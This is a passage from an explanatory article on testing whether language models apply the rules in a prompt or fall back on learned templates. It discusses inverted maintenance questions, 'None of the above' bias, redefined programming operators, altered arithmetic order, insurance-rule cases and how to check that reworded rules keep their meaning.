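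Before the flip, Opus chose a wrong option 22% of the time, and the Mistral models did so 39% to 40% of the time. Afterwards, the shares for "another option" were 16% for Opus and 34% to 35% for the Mistral models. Each model's answers to the inverted questions look a good deal like its ordinary answers, with 15% to 21% of the total moved to "None of the above". A model could produce this pattern if it ignored the flipped readings and sometimes picked the new option anyway, or if it noticed the flip but still judged the old cause to be the most likely of the options.

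### Models choose "None of the above" too rarely

The variant both flips the readings and makes "None of the above" the right answer. Several studies have found that the second change alone causes large drops in accuracy.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers" and changed nothing else. They used MMLU, a public collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions. Every model lost accuracy, by between 10% and 93% in relative terms. On the English version of MMLU, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 0.89 to 0.65, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 0.66 to 0.09.

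The researchers attribute the losses mainly to memorisation. Once the familiar answer is gone, a model can't find the right option by recalling what usually goes with the question, and has to reject the other options one by one. As evidence, they note that the average loss was larger on the public questions (57%) than on the private ones (50%), which models are much less likely to have seen in training.

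*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar conclusion from two versions of medical exam questions. The six models it tested were between 8.8 and 38.2 percentage points less accurate on the second version. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 93% to 84%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%. The researchers argue that a model that reasoned through the medicine would do equally well on both versions, so a drop suggests pattern matching.

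That argument assumes that models have no bias against choosing "None of the other answers", and there is good evidence that many do. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.09, well below the 0.25 expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Having nothing to recall might reduce a model to guessing, but to score this far below chance, it must be avoiding the right option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues offer the explanation that exam writers often include this option but seldom make it the right one, and that models probably learned this in training. Models also lost half their accuracy on the private questions, which further weakens the case for memorisation.

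Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, focus more on the option itself. They tested 28 models on MMLU questions in three forms: the original, one in which "None of the above" replaced the right option, and one in which it replaced a wrong option. Scores fell by 30% to 50% when "None of the above" was right and stayed close to normal when it was wrong. This shows that the phrase's presence alone does not confuse models, but they may still avoid the option, because a model that never chose it would produce the same pattern.

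A training experiment by Tam and colleagues is more informative. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on examples of right and wrong answers to questions that included "None of the above", and compared it with a copy trained only on ordinary questions. Its accuracy when "None of the above" was right rose from 0.285 to 0.577, while its accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed (0.632 and 0.636). Much of the original failure was therefore not due to a lack of knowledge about the subject. But some of the improvement came simply from picking the option more often, because accuracy fell from 0.641 to 0.547 on questions where the option was wrong.

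The exact wording of the correct option also matters. Another small Llama model chose it 13% of the time when it read "Answer not found" and 32% of the time when it read "None of the above", although the logic of the question was the same.

People have a similar difficulty. Tam and colleagues cite a study by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "None of the above" was the right answer. They compare this with Wells's research on eyewitnesses, who tend to pick somebody from a line-up even when they should pick nobody. Few people would conclude from the lower scores that the students had merely memorised their subject.

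A third explanation fits DiagnosticIQ particularly well. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* that models rank the options against each other and choose the best, without deciding whether any of them is right. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly with the options in every possible order, which removes lucky guesses. When they then replaced the right option with "None of the above", GPT-4o chose the replacement about 60% of the time and Llama 3 70B only 23% to 25%.

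Wang and colleagues also turned each option into a separate yes-or-no question. On the MMLU questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right options but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones, so it often accepted several options for the same question. In another test, they replaced the right option with meaningless text and told the model that it could reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply in about 60% of cases, close to its score with "None of the above". Avoiding the phrase "None of the above" therefore can't be the whole explanation.

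DiagnosticIQ's request for the most likely cause "among the options" encourages ranking. Its task is also harder than those in these studies, which removed the right answer before adding the new option. DiagnosticIQ leaves the old answer in place, where it competes with "None of the above". The printed prompt also requires the model to return only its chosen option in a fixed format, which may have limited written reasoning. In the medical study, the models that reason before answering coped best.

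A model could choose "None of the above" rarely on the inverted questions because it avoids that option, because it habitually ranks the options, or because it matches templates. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Most of the models in these earlier studies date from 2023 to early 2025, so it is also unclear how far Opus 4.6 shares their tendency to avoid "None of the above".

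### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest control is to add "None of the above" to the original, unflipped questions. If Opus chose it on 20% of those too, the flip would have made almost no difference, and the case that the model ignores the readings would be much stronger. If Opus chose it on only 2%, the flip would have moved nearly a fifth of its answers in the intended direction. The published 20.7% is compatible with both outcomes.

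It would also help to delete the right option from some unflipped questions, as Tam and colleagues did with MMLU. "None of the above" would then be right for a reason unrelated to inverted readings. If Opus chose it on only half of these questions, a low score on the flipped ones would be much weaker evidence about its ability to evaluate conditions. This version works only for questions with one definite answer. Tam and colleagues cite a question about an unborn animal whose right answer is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo" is close enough to tempt a well-informed reader. Many questions about the "most likely" cause of a fault have the same weakness, so an expert would have to choose suitable ones.

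Free-text answers would remove the options. The prompt could give the flipped readings and ask, "What, if anything, should the technician check?" A model could then reply that the readings look normal, without having to choose an unpopular option over a familiar one. This takes more work, because somebody has to decide whether each reply matches the old answer, ideally without knowing which version of the question the model was given. The grader also needs a rule for near-synonyms, because the sample prompt in the DiagnosticIQ paper lists "Belts are loose or broken" and "Broken Belt" as separate options, and a free-text reply about a belt could match either.

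None of these changes would correct a wrong answer key, which requires experts to answer the inverted questions themselves. De Silva and colleagues report that they verified the variant manually, but if all 6,690 questions are in the results, the check removed none. Bedi and colleagues set a better example by asking a clinician to check whether "None of the other answers" was right in each of 100 altered questions. They kept only 68, even though their alteration was simpler than an inversion, since it changed a single option and left the patient's symptoms alone.

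The judges should be about as experienced as the people who wrote the rules, who typically had 10 to 15 years of running such equipment. The nine engineers who took the ordinary test would not be suitable, because they agreed with each other only to a limited extent and none of them found the keyed answer on 12 of the 40 questions. One inverted scenario from each rule would make 118 questions, which a small panel could manage.

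The expert panel should see exactly what the models see, without the answer key, and should be allowed to answer "cannot tell". If the experts agree on "None of the above", as they probably would for the computer-room air conditioner, the question is a valid inversion. If they keep the old answer, as they might for the stopped chiller drawing under 5 kW, the question can serve as a control, on which a good model should also keep its answer. Judging the claim about templates requires the persistence rate on the valid inversions, counting only questions that the model answered correctly before the flip.

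## Inverting rules that the prompt states in full

DiagnosticIQ's prompt leaves out the maintenance rule, so only an expert can tell whether inverting a question changes its answer. When a prompt states the whole rule, a program can compute the answer and no expert is needed. If the prompt also says that only the stated rules count, outside knowledge gives a model no good reason to answer differently.

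A rule stated in the prompt can reveal template matching only if it conflicts with a *prior*, an association that the model learned in training, such as "the sign + means addition". Suppose the prompt redefines + as subtraction and the problem is 5 + 3. A model that applies the rule answers 2, and one that relies on its prior answers 8. Arithmetic and programming suit this test because models have strong priors about them and the answers are exact.

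### A small language with its rules in the prompt

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark built around a simplified version of the C programming language. This simplified version has whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, "if … else" choices and "while" loops. In the main task, a model reads a program and predicts the final value of every variable, and its answer counts as correct only if every value is.

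The prompt also contains the language's *formal semantics*, a complete set of rules for running any program written in it. The rule for computing a sum has the premise v₃ = v₁ + v₂ and the conclusion that the expression "v₁ + v₂" in the program becomes v₃. The + in the premise is ordinary addition, while the + in the conclusion is only a symbol in the program's text. To make that symbol mean subtraction, a tester changes the premise to v₃ = v₁ − v₂ and leaves the conclusion alone. In the prompt, the tester also instructs the model to use only these rules and to assume they are correct.

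Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two notations. *Small-step operational semantics* breaks every calculation into very small steps. Addition requires three rules (simplify the left side, simplify the right side, compute the sum), and the whole language requires 78. The *K framework*, a system for defining programming languages, uses one rule for addition and 36 in total.

They then altered the rules in two ways. The swapped version exchanges the meanings of six pairs of operators: plus and minus, times and divide, less-than and greater-than, at-most and at-least, equal and not-equal, "and" and "or". The new-symbol version keeps every meaning but replaces the operators and words such as "while" with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, an ancient alphabet that rarely appears in training data.

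The main test uses 162 programs that the researchers adapted by hand from public coding problems. A typical program is 19 lines long. The researchers replaced descriptive variable names with random strings, so a model can't infer what a program does from a name like "maxIter". They computed the correct answers by running the programs under each set of rules.

### One program under both changes

Here is a three-line program, leaving out the lines that declare the variables:

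```
x = 8;
y = (x + 2);
if (y < 20) { z = 1; } else { z = 0; };
```

Under the ordinary rules, y is 10. Since 10 is less than 20, z is 1.

Under the swapped rules, the second line subtracts, so y is 6. The third line now tests whether 6 is *greater* than 20. It isn't, so z is 0.

In the new-symbol version, the second line might read "y ◇ (x △ 2)", where the rules define ◇ as assignment and △ as addition. The final values are the ordinary ones, 10 and 1, but a model has to get the meaning of △ from the rules.

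A model might also apply one swap and forget the other. In this program, each combination leaves different final values:

| Meaning the model gives to + | Meaning the model gives to < | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | Swapped | 6 | 0 |
| Swapped | Ordinary | 6 | 1 |
| Ordinary | Swapped | 10 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 10 | 1 |

A wrong answer therefore shows on which operator the model reverted to its prior. This doesn't work for every program. If the third line compared y with 9 instead of 20, z would be 0 under both the ordinary and the swapped rules, because the two swaps would cancel out. Requiring every variable to be right protects the benchmark from most such coincidences. In this example, y would still differ between the two sets of rules.

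Thimmaiah and colleagues report how often models were right, but not how many of the wrong answers matched the ordinary meanings, so their results don't give a persistence rate. Anyone with the models' answers could compute one by also running each program under the ordinary rules.

The prompt also includes one worked example, which needs the same care as the examples in Yan and colleagues' swap of AND and OR. In the printed template, the example sets a to 10 and b to 23, combines them with an operator that the testing software fills in, and gives the result as 33. Under the swapped rules, this is correct only if the software fills in a minus sign, and the example then demonstrates part of the swap. A plus sign would make the example contradict the rules and encourage the error that the test is meant to detect. The best model's near-perfect scores under the swap suggest that the example is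 consistent, but anyone who reuses the benchmark can confirm this by printing a finished prompt.

### Can the models read the rules?

To check whether a model might fail because it can't read the notation, the researchers gave models a plain English description of a rule and asked them to pick the matching formal rule from five options. They also ran the task in reverse, giving models a formal rule and asking for the matching description. Where possible, the wrong options came from closely related rules, such as the rule for simplifying the left side of a sum when the right answer was the rule for computing it. Each model answered 200 questions per task for each version of the rules.

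Most models scored close to 100%, including on the swapped rules. The two clear exceptions, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini, reached about 80% to 90% at best when choosing small-step rules from descriptions. So most of the models could recognise a rule stating that + subtracts, but these scores don't show whether they would apply it in the middle of a program.

### Accuracy under swapped rules and new symbols

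The study covers 11 models. The table gives the percentage of human-written programs for which six of them got every final value right:

| Model | Small-step: ordinary | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: new symbols | K: ordinary | K: swapped | K: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, with written reasoning | 77 | 2 | 48 | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 | 93 | 21 | 72 |
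| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Scores under the ordinary rules provide almost no evidence of whether a model uses those rules. With no rules in the prompt, GPT-5-mini scored 100% and Llama scored 75%, the same as with the K rules. This deleted-rule baseline shows that both models could already run such programs.

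Llama's score fell from 75% under the ordinary K rules to 3% under the swapped ones. Written reasoning had raised its ordinary score from 29% to 75%, but did not improve its swapped score, which was 4% without it. Written reasoning evidently helped Llama keep track of a program only when the operators had their usual meanings.

Results from the swap alone can't show why a model fails, because any changed rule requires the model to look up each operator and remember what it now does. The new-symbol version requires the same lookups and is in some ways harder, since it changes more of the language and uses letters that are unfamiliar to models. If lookup were the whole problem, new symbols should lower scores at least as much as the swap does. Llama's score in K fell 19 points with new symbols and 72 with the swap. The swap adds a familiar meaning that competes with the stated one, so the difference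 between the two losses is evidence that the model falls back on its prior.

That difference only roughly measures the prior's strength, because a model can sometimes guess what a new symbol means from the surrounding code. In a loop that contains "i ◇ (i △ 1)", △ probably means plus, since programs usually count upwards. Such guesses are often right even if the model ignores the rules, so the new-symbol scores may overstate how well models follow rules.

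The new letters could also cause trouble because models read text in chunks called tokens, and a rare letter may take several, which makes the prompt longer. The researchers therefore tried other symbols that each take a single token. GPT-4o-mini did no better with these, scoring 19% with written reasoning and the small-step rules, compared with 22% for the original letters. This is a fairly weak check, because it covers one model that was already doing badly. The runs also may not be fully comparable, because the same model scored 27% with the original letters in the main results, and the gap between runs is wider in K (18% and 38%).

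### Finding a rule and using it

Accuracy under the swap can depend heavily on the notation. QwQ 32B got 71% of the programs right with the K rules and 7% with the small-step rules, although both sets of rules define the same language. o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, getting 63% right compared with 41% in K. The ranking of the two models therefore reverses between notations, which a test using only one would have missed.

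Another task in the benchmark gives a model a single statement and asks it to list, in order, the numbers of the rules needed to run it. With the small-step rules, QwQ's score on this task fell only from 49% to 44% under the swap, while its score for final values fell from 98% to 7%. This is probably because a model can find the rule for + by looking for the + symbol, but to get the right final value it must also do what the rule's premise requires. Listing the right rules is therefore weak evidence that a model has applied them.

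### What Gemini's scores do to the general claim

On short programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clear exception to the general claim in the paper's title. It scored 97% and 98% with swapped operators. In K, it scored three points higher with swapped operators than with new symbols, a difference of only about five programs. A model can therefore follow prompt instructions that contradict a very strong prior.

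Longer programs are harder for the model. The researchers also tested it on 165 programs that a language model had translated from competition code, typically 106 lines long, and 165 that a random program generator had written, typically 794 lines long.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Small-step: ordinary | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: new symbols | K: ordinary | K: swapped | K: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
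| Human-written | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Translated by a model | 94 | 87 | 93 | 94 | 85 | 91 |
| Randomly generated | 69 | 39 | 47 | 69 | 26 | 49 |

On the generated programs in K, Gemini fell from 69% to 26% under the swap. New symbols alone brought it down to 49%, so a good part of the loss comes from difficulty using unfamiliar rules in a very long program. The further drop to 26% points to priors. With the small-step rules, that further drop is only eight points.

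Rare slips also add up over longer programs. The human-written programs typically take about 20 steps to run and the generated ones about 190. If Gemini's three-point loss on the human-written programs in K came from independent slips, each of which spoiled the answer, it made about one slip every 650 steps and would get through 190 steps without one about 75% of the time. It was right on 69% of the generated programs before the swap, so we would expect about 52% after it. Its actual accuracy was much lower, at 26%, but the generated programs also have longer expressions, with more operators to misread at each step.

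On the generated programs in K, Gemini got 94% of individual variables right with the ordinary rules, 85% with new symbols and only 53% with swapped operators, which suggests more than occasional slips. Its errors usually affected a few variables with new symbols, but about half of them with swapped operators. Returning to an operator's ordinary meaning just once, early in a program, could cause this, for example by sending the program down the wrong branch.

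So the results support a narrower claim than the title makes. In 2025, many models lost track of redefined operators even in 19-line programs, while the best models did so mainly in long ones. All the tested models are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

### Reversing the order of arithmetic

*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on mathematics problems with altered rules. Its main example reverses the usual order of operations, so that addition comes before multiplication. Under this rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 5 × 4, or 20, instead of 14.

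The researchers started with 500 problems from MATH, a public collection of competition questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented a rule change for each problem and rewrote it to fit. After the researchers removed unsolvable problems, 472 remained. They used these to compare two ways of training three small models. *Outcome supervision* rewards a correct final answer, while *process supervision* rewards correct intermediate steps.

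| Model | Outcome: ordinary rules | Outcome: altered rules | Process: ordinary rules | Process: altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0% | 38.1% | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2% | 43.6% | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Altering the rules lowered the outcome-trained models' scores by 24 to 36 points and the process-trained models' scores by 8 to 11. The study has no new-symbol version, so it can't separate the effect of priors from that of difficulty as PLSemanticsBench does, but comparing the training methods partly separates them. Both versions of a model were tested on the same altered problems and scored about the same on the ordinary ones, so the difficulty of the altered problems can't explain the whole drop after outcome training.

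The answer key is less reliable than one that a program computes, because a language model wrote the altered problems. Some rule changes may be ambiguous, and some may leave the old answer correct. Probably no more than about a quarter of the answers in the key are wrong, since the process-trained Qwen2.5-7B matched the key on 73% of the altered problems and a model would seldom match a wrong answer by chance.

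Chen and colleagues attribute the result to what training rewards. If the usual order of operations always leads to the rewarded answer, a model gets no extra reward for checking the prompt for a different order. They support this with a mathematical argument, but it assumes that the shortcut of using the usual order predicts the reward as well as real reasoning does and is much easier to learn. The conclusion that training favours the shortcut follows almost directly from those assumptions, so the experiment is better evidence. It would be stronger if the paper made clear whether the process-trained models had practised with altered rules.

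They also argue that larger models may become better at memorising shortcuts, because the gap grew from 30 points in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 36 in the 7-billion one. But the larger model, like Claude Opus in DiagnosticIQ, had more correct answers to lose. The smaller model kept 56% of its ordinary accuracy under the altered rules and the larger one kept 55%, so there is no sign that size made the problem worse.

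Outcome-trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that addition now came before multiplication, then used the normal order in their next calculations. A grader should therefore check the result and not give credit for repeating the rule.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests a related conflict, between an instruction and a model's habits. Its prompts ask for things that training usually discourages, such as computer code without comments or text with deliberate mistakes. A failure shows that the model followed a habit instead of the instruction. Most of these instructions have no conditions to check, however, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about rule evaluation.

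### Exceptions and exact thresholds

Legal and insurance rules often contain exceptions to exceptions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave models the full text of such rules and the facts of a case, then asked for a decision. All three are affiliated with Aethis, which develops the rule engine that the study compares with the models. The engine scored 100% on their benchmark, but the answer key consists of rules encoded for the engine, so the score shows only that the engine runs those rules consistently. The authors have released their test cases and results.

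One set of rules, for an invented spacecraft licence, requires pilots to have 500 flight hours and a licence (together, L). People aged 60 or over are exempt (A), unless the mission is orbital (O). Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is always exempt (T). A candidate therefore qualifies if L ∨ (A ∧ ¬O) ∨ T is true, and a 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence qualifies through T alone. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 got this case right in all three attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 in one of three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The paper suggests that the weaker performers treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age.

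Another set concerns insurance for construction projects. Builders sometimes have to damage sound work to reach a defective part, and the policy normally excludes the cost of this "access damage". Projects worth at least £100 million get the cover back, except when the defect is in the design. At £500 million or more, that exception no longer applies. If all the policy's other conditions hold, the answer changes several times:

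| Project value | Type of defect | Is the access damage covered? |
|---|---|---|
| £99 million | Workmanship | No |
| £100 million | Workmanship | Yes |
| £200 million | Design | No |
| £500 million | Design | Yes |

These cases change the facts and keep the rule fixed, so they lack the control in which only the rule changes. A model that answers from habit will still get some of them wrong, for example if it has learned that insurers exclude access damage or that large projects get better cover. The cases set exactly at a threshold test the boundary, as a reading of 80 degrees does in the valve rule. In March, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected the £500 million design claim but accepted the same claim at £800 million.

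When Simpson and colleagues repeated the tests in April with the same prompts and model names, most of these failures had disappeared. GPT-5.4 answered all 58 insurance cases correctly, up from 56 in March, and also got 16 new ones right. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 61 to 67 of the 68 spacecraft cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60.

Chance is unlikely to explain Opus's improvement, because in March it got all 70 attempts wrong when it was tested ten times on each of the seven cases it had failed. The paper concludes that the companies had updated the models without announcing it. A change in the testing software could also explain the improvement, though the paper reports that the software stayed the same. An earlier fault in that software had cut off some of GPT-5.3's responses before the answer and counted them as errors, lowering its score on 11 cases from 64% to 27%. Either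 way, a test result needs a date and a saved copy of the prompts and responses, because the model's name may not be enough to reproduce it.

A revised prompt, intended to fix the March failures, included an instruction to consider each exemption separately. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but Opus now approved 20 candidates who did not qualify, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. Counting only the cases in which an exemption applies would have made the new prompt look like an improvement.

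There is much less evidence that reasoning effort matters. In April the researchers wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 answered all 20 correctly at its "low" reasoning setting and 19 at its default setting. The setting names are misleading, because the model reasoned at length on every case at the low setting and on none at the default. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored 19, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 18.

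The whole difference between the two GPT-5.4 settings comes from one case, which Sonnet and Opus also got wrong. The case is a claim for access damage on a £200 million project where the defective part had not caused any other damage. According to the key, an earlier clause blocks the claim before the cover for large projects can apply. All three models answered that the policy covers the claim, which is a natural reading of a clause that restores access cover for large projects. In support of the key, the paper cites a commentary in the policy text that describes this gap in cover. But the lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance cases, and no insurance specialist has checked them. The key for this case should be rechecked, since models from two companies gave the same answer against it.

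An earlier version of the paper reported that reasoning effort had the opposite effect, with GPT-5.4 getting only 7 of 11 cases right at the low setting. The authors withdrew that finding after they repeated the test, got 11 out of 11, and could not find the code behind the original figure. They have committed in advance to a larger comparison, with 66 cases and three levels of effort, but had not run it by July 2026.

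## Rewriting a rule without changing its meaning

A rewording test, unlike an inversion test, works only if the two versions of a rule are equivalent. If the new text drops a condition or shifts a threshold, a model that evaluates it correctly may give a different answer, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the wording confused the model.

### Six rewordings of the valve rule

Some rewordings need a sentence that can be true or false, and "inspect the valve" is an instruction. The starting point here is therefore "If the fan is running and the temperature is above 80, the valve needs inspecting." Suppose the fan is running, the temperature is 85, and the question is whether it follows that the valve needs inspecting. The answer is yes for every version in this table:

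| Kind of rewording | Reworded rule | What a lost answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | If the fan is on and the temperature exceeds 80, the valve requires inspection. | The model depends on particular words |
| Reordered conditions | If the temperature is above 80 and the fan is running, the valve needs inspecting. | The model depends on the order of the parts |
| Change of notation | fan = on AND temp > 80 → valve needs inspecting | The model depends on prose or on symbols |
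| De Morgan | If it is not true that the fan is off or the temperature is at most 80, the valve needs inspecting. | The model has trouble with negation |
| Contraposition | If the valve does not need inspecting, the fan is off or the temperature is at most 80. | The model has trouble reasoning backwards |
| "If A then B" as "not A or B" | At least one of these is true: the fan is off, the temperature is at most 80, or the valve needs inspecting. | The model has trouble working by elimination |

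The first three rewordings don't change the reasoning required, but the last three add a step. To use the contrapositive, a model has to recognize that the fan is not off and the temperature is not at most 80, and then conclude that the "if" part must be false. A model could check both conditions correctly and still fail to draw that conclusion. A new error after a synonym or a change of order is therefore better evidence of template matching than a new error after contraposition, so a test should report results for each kind of rewording separately.

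De Silva and colleagues made several edits to each question in DiagnosticIQ Pert, another variant of their maintenance benchmark. They shuffled the conditions and the options, put the option labels in brackets, changed the label letters and replaced the final question with another from a set of templates. If a model's answer changes, nobody can tell which edit caused it.

Ordinary requests often have the structure shown in the last row of the table, even though it looks artificial there. *GroundCocoa* (Kohli, Kumar and Sun, 2024) tests whether models can match a traveller's requirements to one of five flights. A program generated the requirements as "or" clauses joined by "and", and the researchers turned them into everyday English. In one request, the ticket must cost less than $9,600 if the traveller is not stopping in New York or Dublin. In "or" form, the flight stops in one of those cities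 or the ticket costs less than $9,600.

Everyday English can add an order of preference that the logical rule doesn't contain. Another request in the same collection asks to leave before 3 pm and continues, "if that's not possible, I'll take a direct flight." Read as logic, this accepts any flight that leaves before 3 pm or is direct. But the wording makes the direct flight a fallback, so a careful reader might reject a direct evening flight when another option leaves at noon.

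### Where the meaning gets lost

A few kinds of mistake account for many bad rewordings. Each row below includes a case that separates the two versions:

| Original | Reworded | Case that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature is at least 80 | The temperature is more than 80 | Exactly 80 degrees |
| The fan or the pump is running, and in either case the temperature is above 80 | The fan is running or the pump is running and the temperature is above 80 | Fan running, 75 degrees |
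| Inspect the valve if the fan is running and the temperature is above 80, unless the valve is new | Inspect the valve if the fan is running and the temperature is above 80 | New valve, fan running, 85 degrees |
| The valve is more than 97% open | The valve is nearly fully open | 95% open |
| The pH is 4, 5 or 6 | The pH is between 4 and 6 | A pH of 4.5 |

The rewording in the second row can change the rule's meaning because English has no brackets to group conditions. The sentence can be read to mean that a running fan is enough by itself, whatever the temperature. One of the DiagnosticIQ rules has this structure twice, with two "or" groups inside an "and". The benchmark mostly avoids the problem by giving each complete scenario its own question.

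"Nearly fully open" causes a different problem, which is that the question no longer has a certain answer. At 95%, the original condition is definitely false, but readers could reasonably disagree about whether the reworded one is true.

Converting units can also change a rule's meaning. A temperature of 80°F is about 27°C, but a *difference* of 3°F is about 1.7°C. Converting that difference as if it were a thermometer reading gives about −16°C.

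The pH example comes from *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026), a benchmark in which a program generates invented scientific data, writes questions about the data from templates and computes the answers. Three language models then rewrote the questions to sound like a researcher's. Most of the questions state conditions for selecting data, so rewording can change their meaning in the same ways it can change a rule's. Where the template listed pH values of 4.0, 5.0 and 6.0, Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote that the acidity "ranged from 4.0 to 6.0". The new wording selects the wrong data only if the dataset contains other pH values in that range.

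A more serious error occurred in a question about oscillators, systems that swing back and forth and may eventually stop. The template selected measurements in which the time until the oscillations died out was at most 269.3. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, correctly reworded this as "no greater than 269.3 seconds". Qwen3 4B wrote that the oscillations "have not yet died out within 269.3 seconds", which selects exactly the measurements that the original excludes. A model that applied this inverted rule correctly would have been marked wrong.

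Testers should be especially careful when they reword a rule they have already inverted, because the model that writes the new version has its own priors and may restore the familiar rule.

### Checking that two versions are equivalent

It helps to start from the formal rule, as Kohli and colleagues did. Their program generated the logic with SymPy, a mathematics package, and filled in a template sentence for each condition, such as "Travel Time should be more than 22 hours and 30 minutes." GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased each "or" clause separately, and then the researchers joined the clauses and had it paraphrase the whole request. Because the program already had the formal rule, it could compute which flights qualified without interpreting the English.

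The next step is to check that every number, unit, comparison, connective, negation and exception in the original has a counterpart in the new version, and that nothing has been added. A program can do part of this. In the arithmetic study described in the first section, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash to preserve all numbers and not to add or remove constraints or units. A program then compared the numbers in the two versions, and if they differed, the model had to try again.

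This check is easy to run and catches many omissions, but it can reject good paraphrases and accept bad ones. The oscillator question also required a coupling strength of "0.0" and a trial number of "1". GPT-OSS wrote these as "zero" and "one", so a strict comparison of digits would reject its correct version. Comparing only the question's two thresholds would accept that version, but it would also accept Qwen's reversed version, which keeps both thresholds. The check also doesn't detect missing conditions that contain no numbers, such as the name "chi-square", which Gemma left out of a question about a statistical test.

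A stronger check is to translate the new version back into formal notation and compare the two formulas. The translator can be a person or another model, but should not see the original. A solver then searches for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver returns an example, which shows the tester what to fix. For "at least 80" and "more than 80", the example would be a temperature of exactly 80. For a rule with only a few yes-or-no conditions, a truth table can replace the solver.

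The solver also needs to know which cases are possible. "Above 80" and "at least 81" are equivalent if the thermometer shows only whole numbers, but not if it can show 80.5.

The arithmetic study used a simpler check, comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the original and paraphrased versions of each problem. The answers often matched more than 95% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the paraphrases kept their meaning, because changing an arithmetic problem usually changes its answer. The same check would be much weaker for yes-or-no questions about rules, where a single answer could easily match even if the paraphrase had changed "and" to "or".

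Gemini had also written the paraphrases it was answering. Bentham and Srikumar found that models generally responded more consistently to their own paraphrases than to those of other models, perhaps because a model can resolve ambiguities it introduced. A different model should therefore answer the paraphrases. Even then, a tester should not discard every paraphrase on which the answers disagree, because some will be faithful rewordings that confuse models, which the test needs.

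Translating back can also miss errors, because a translator who knows what such rules normally require may repair a faulty sentence without noticing. The solver will then report that the two versions are equivalent, so people should read at least a sample of the rewordings.

### What human audits have found

Kohli and colleagues manually checked every request in GroundCocoa, whose test set has 728 different requests, and corrected them where necessary. This shows that a full check is feasible at this scale. They don't report how many requests needed correcting, so we can't tell how often GPT-4 Turbo made mistakes.

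Bentham and Srikumar do give figures. They took 50 questions at random and compared each model's paraphrase with the original:

| Paraphrasing model | Equivalent to the original | Unambiguous | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 68% | 96% |

Gemma's paraphrases were almost always fluent, but more than a third of them changed the meaning. Fluency therefore doesn't show that a paraphrase is faithful, and a reviewer who reads quickly may approve sentences that a solver would reject. Model size didn't predict faithfulness either, since Gemma is the largest of the three models.

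The choice of paraphrasing model can change a study's apparent result. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 2 percentage points lower on GPT-OSS's paraphrases than on the original questions, and about 16 points lower on Gemma's. A researcher who had used only Gemma might have concluded that Opus is very sensitive to wording, when much of the loss probably came from paraphrases that changed the questions' meaning. Bentham and Srikumar therefore avoid averaging the results across the three sets of paraphrases.

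An audit of 50 questions is fairly small, so the true rate of equivalence could plausibly be anywhere between 87% and 99% for GPT-OSS, and between 48% and 74% for Gemma. Even if all 50 rewordings had passed, as many as 6% of the full set could still be faulty, which is enough to lower a model's accuracy by several points. A tester who wants to interpret a drop of that size should audit a few hundred rewordings.

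The sample should include every kind of rewording, because synonyms are easier to get right than contrapositives. Reviewers will probably also catch more errors by deciding specific cases, such as a temperature of exactly 80 or a new valve, than by only judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

### A missing condition in DiagnosticIQ

De Silva and colleagues also made a version of DiagnosticIQ, called Verbose, that replaces the list of readings with sentences. They grouped similar questions to find 10 representative ones, rewrote the conditions of those 10 by hand, and had Mistral Large rewrite the rest using those as examples. They don't describe any check that the new versions were equivalent to the originals.

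Their paper prints the prompt with one of the worked examples. It concerns an air handler with four conditions:

| Condition in the original | Prose version |
|---|---|
| The air handler is running | "The asset is running" |
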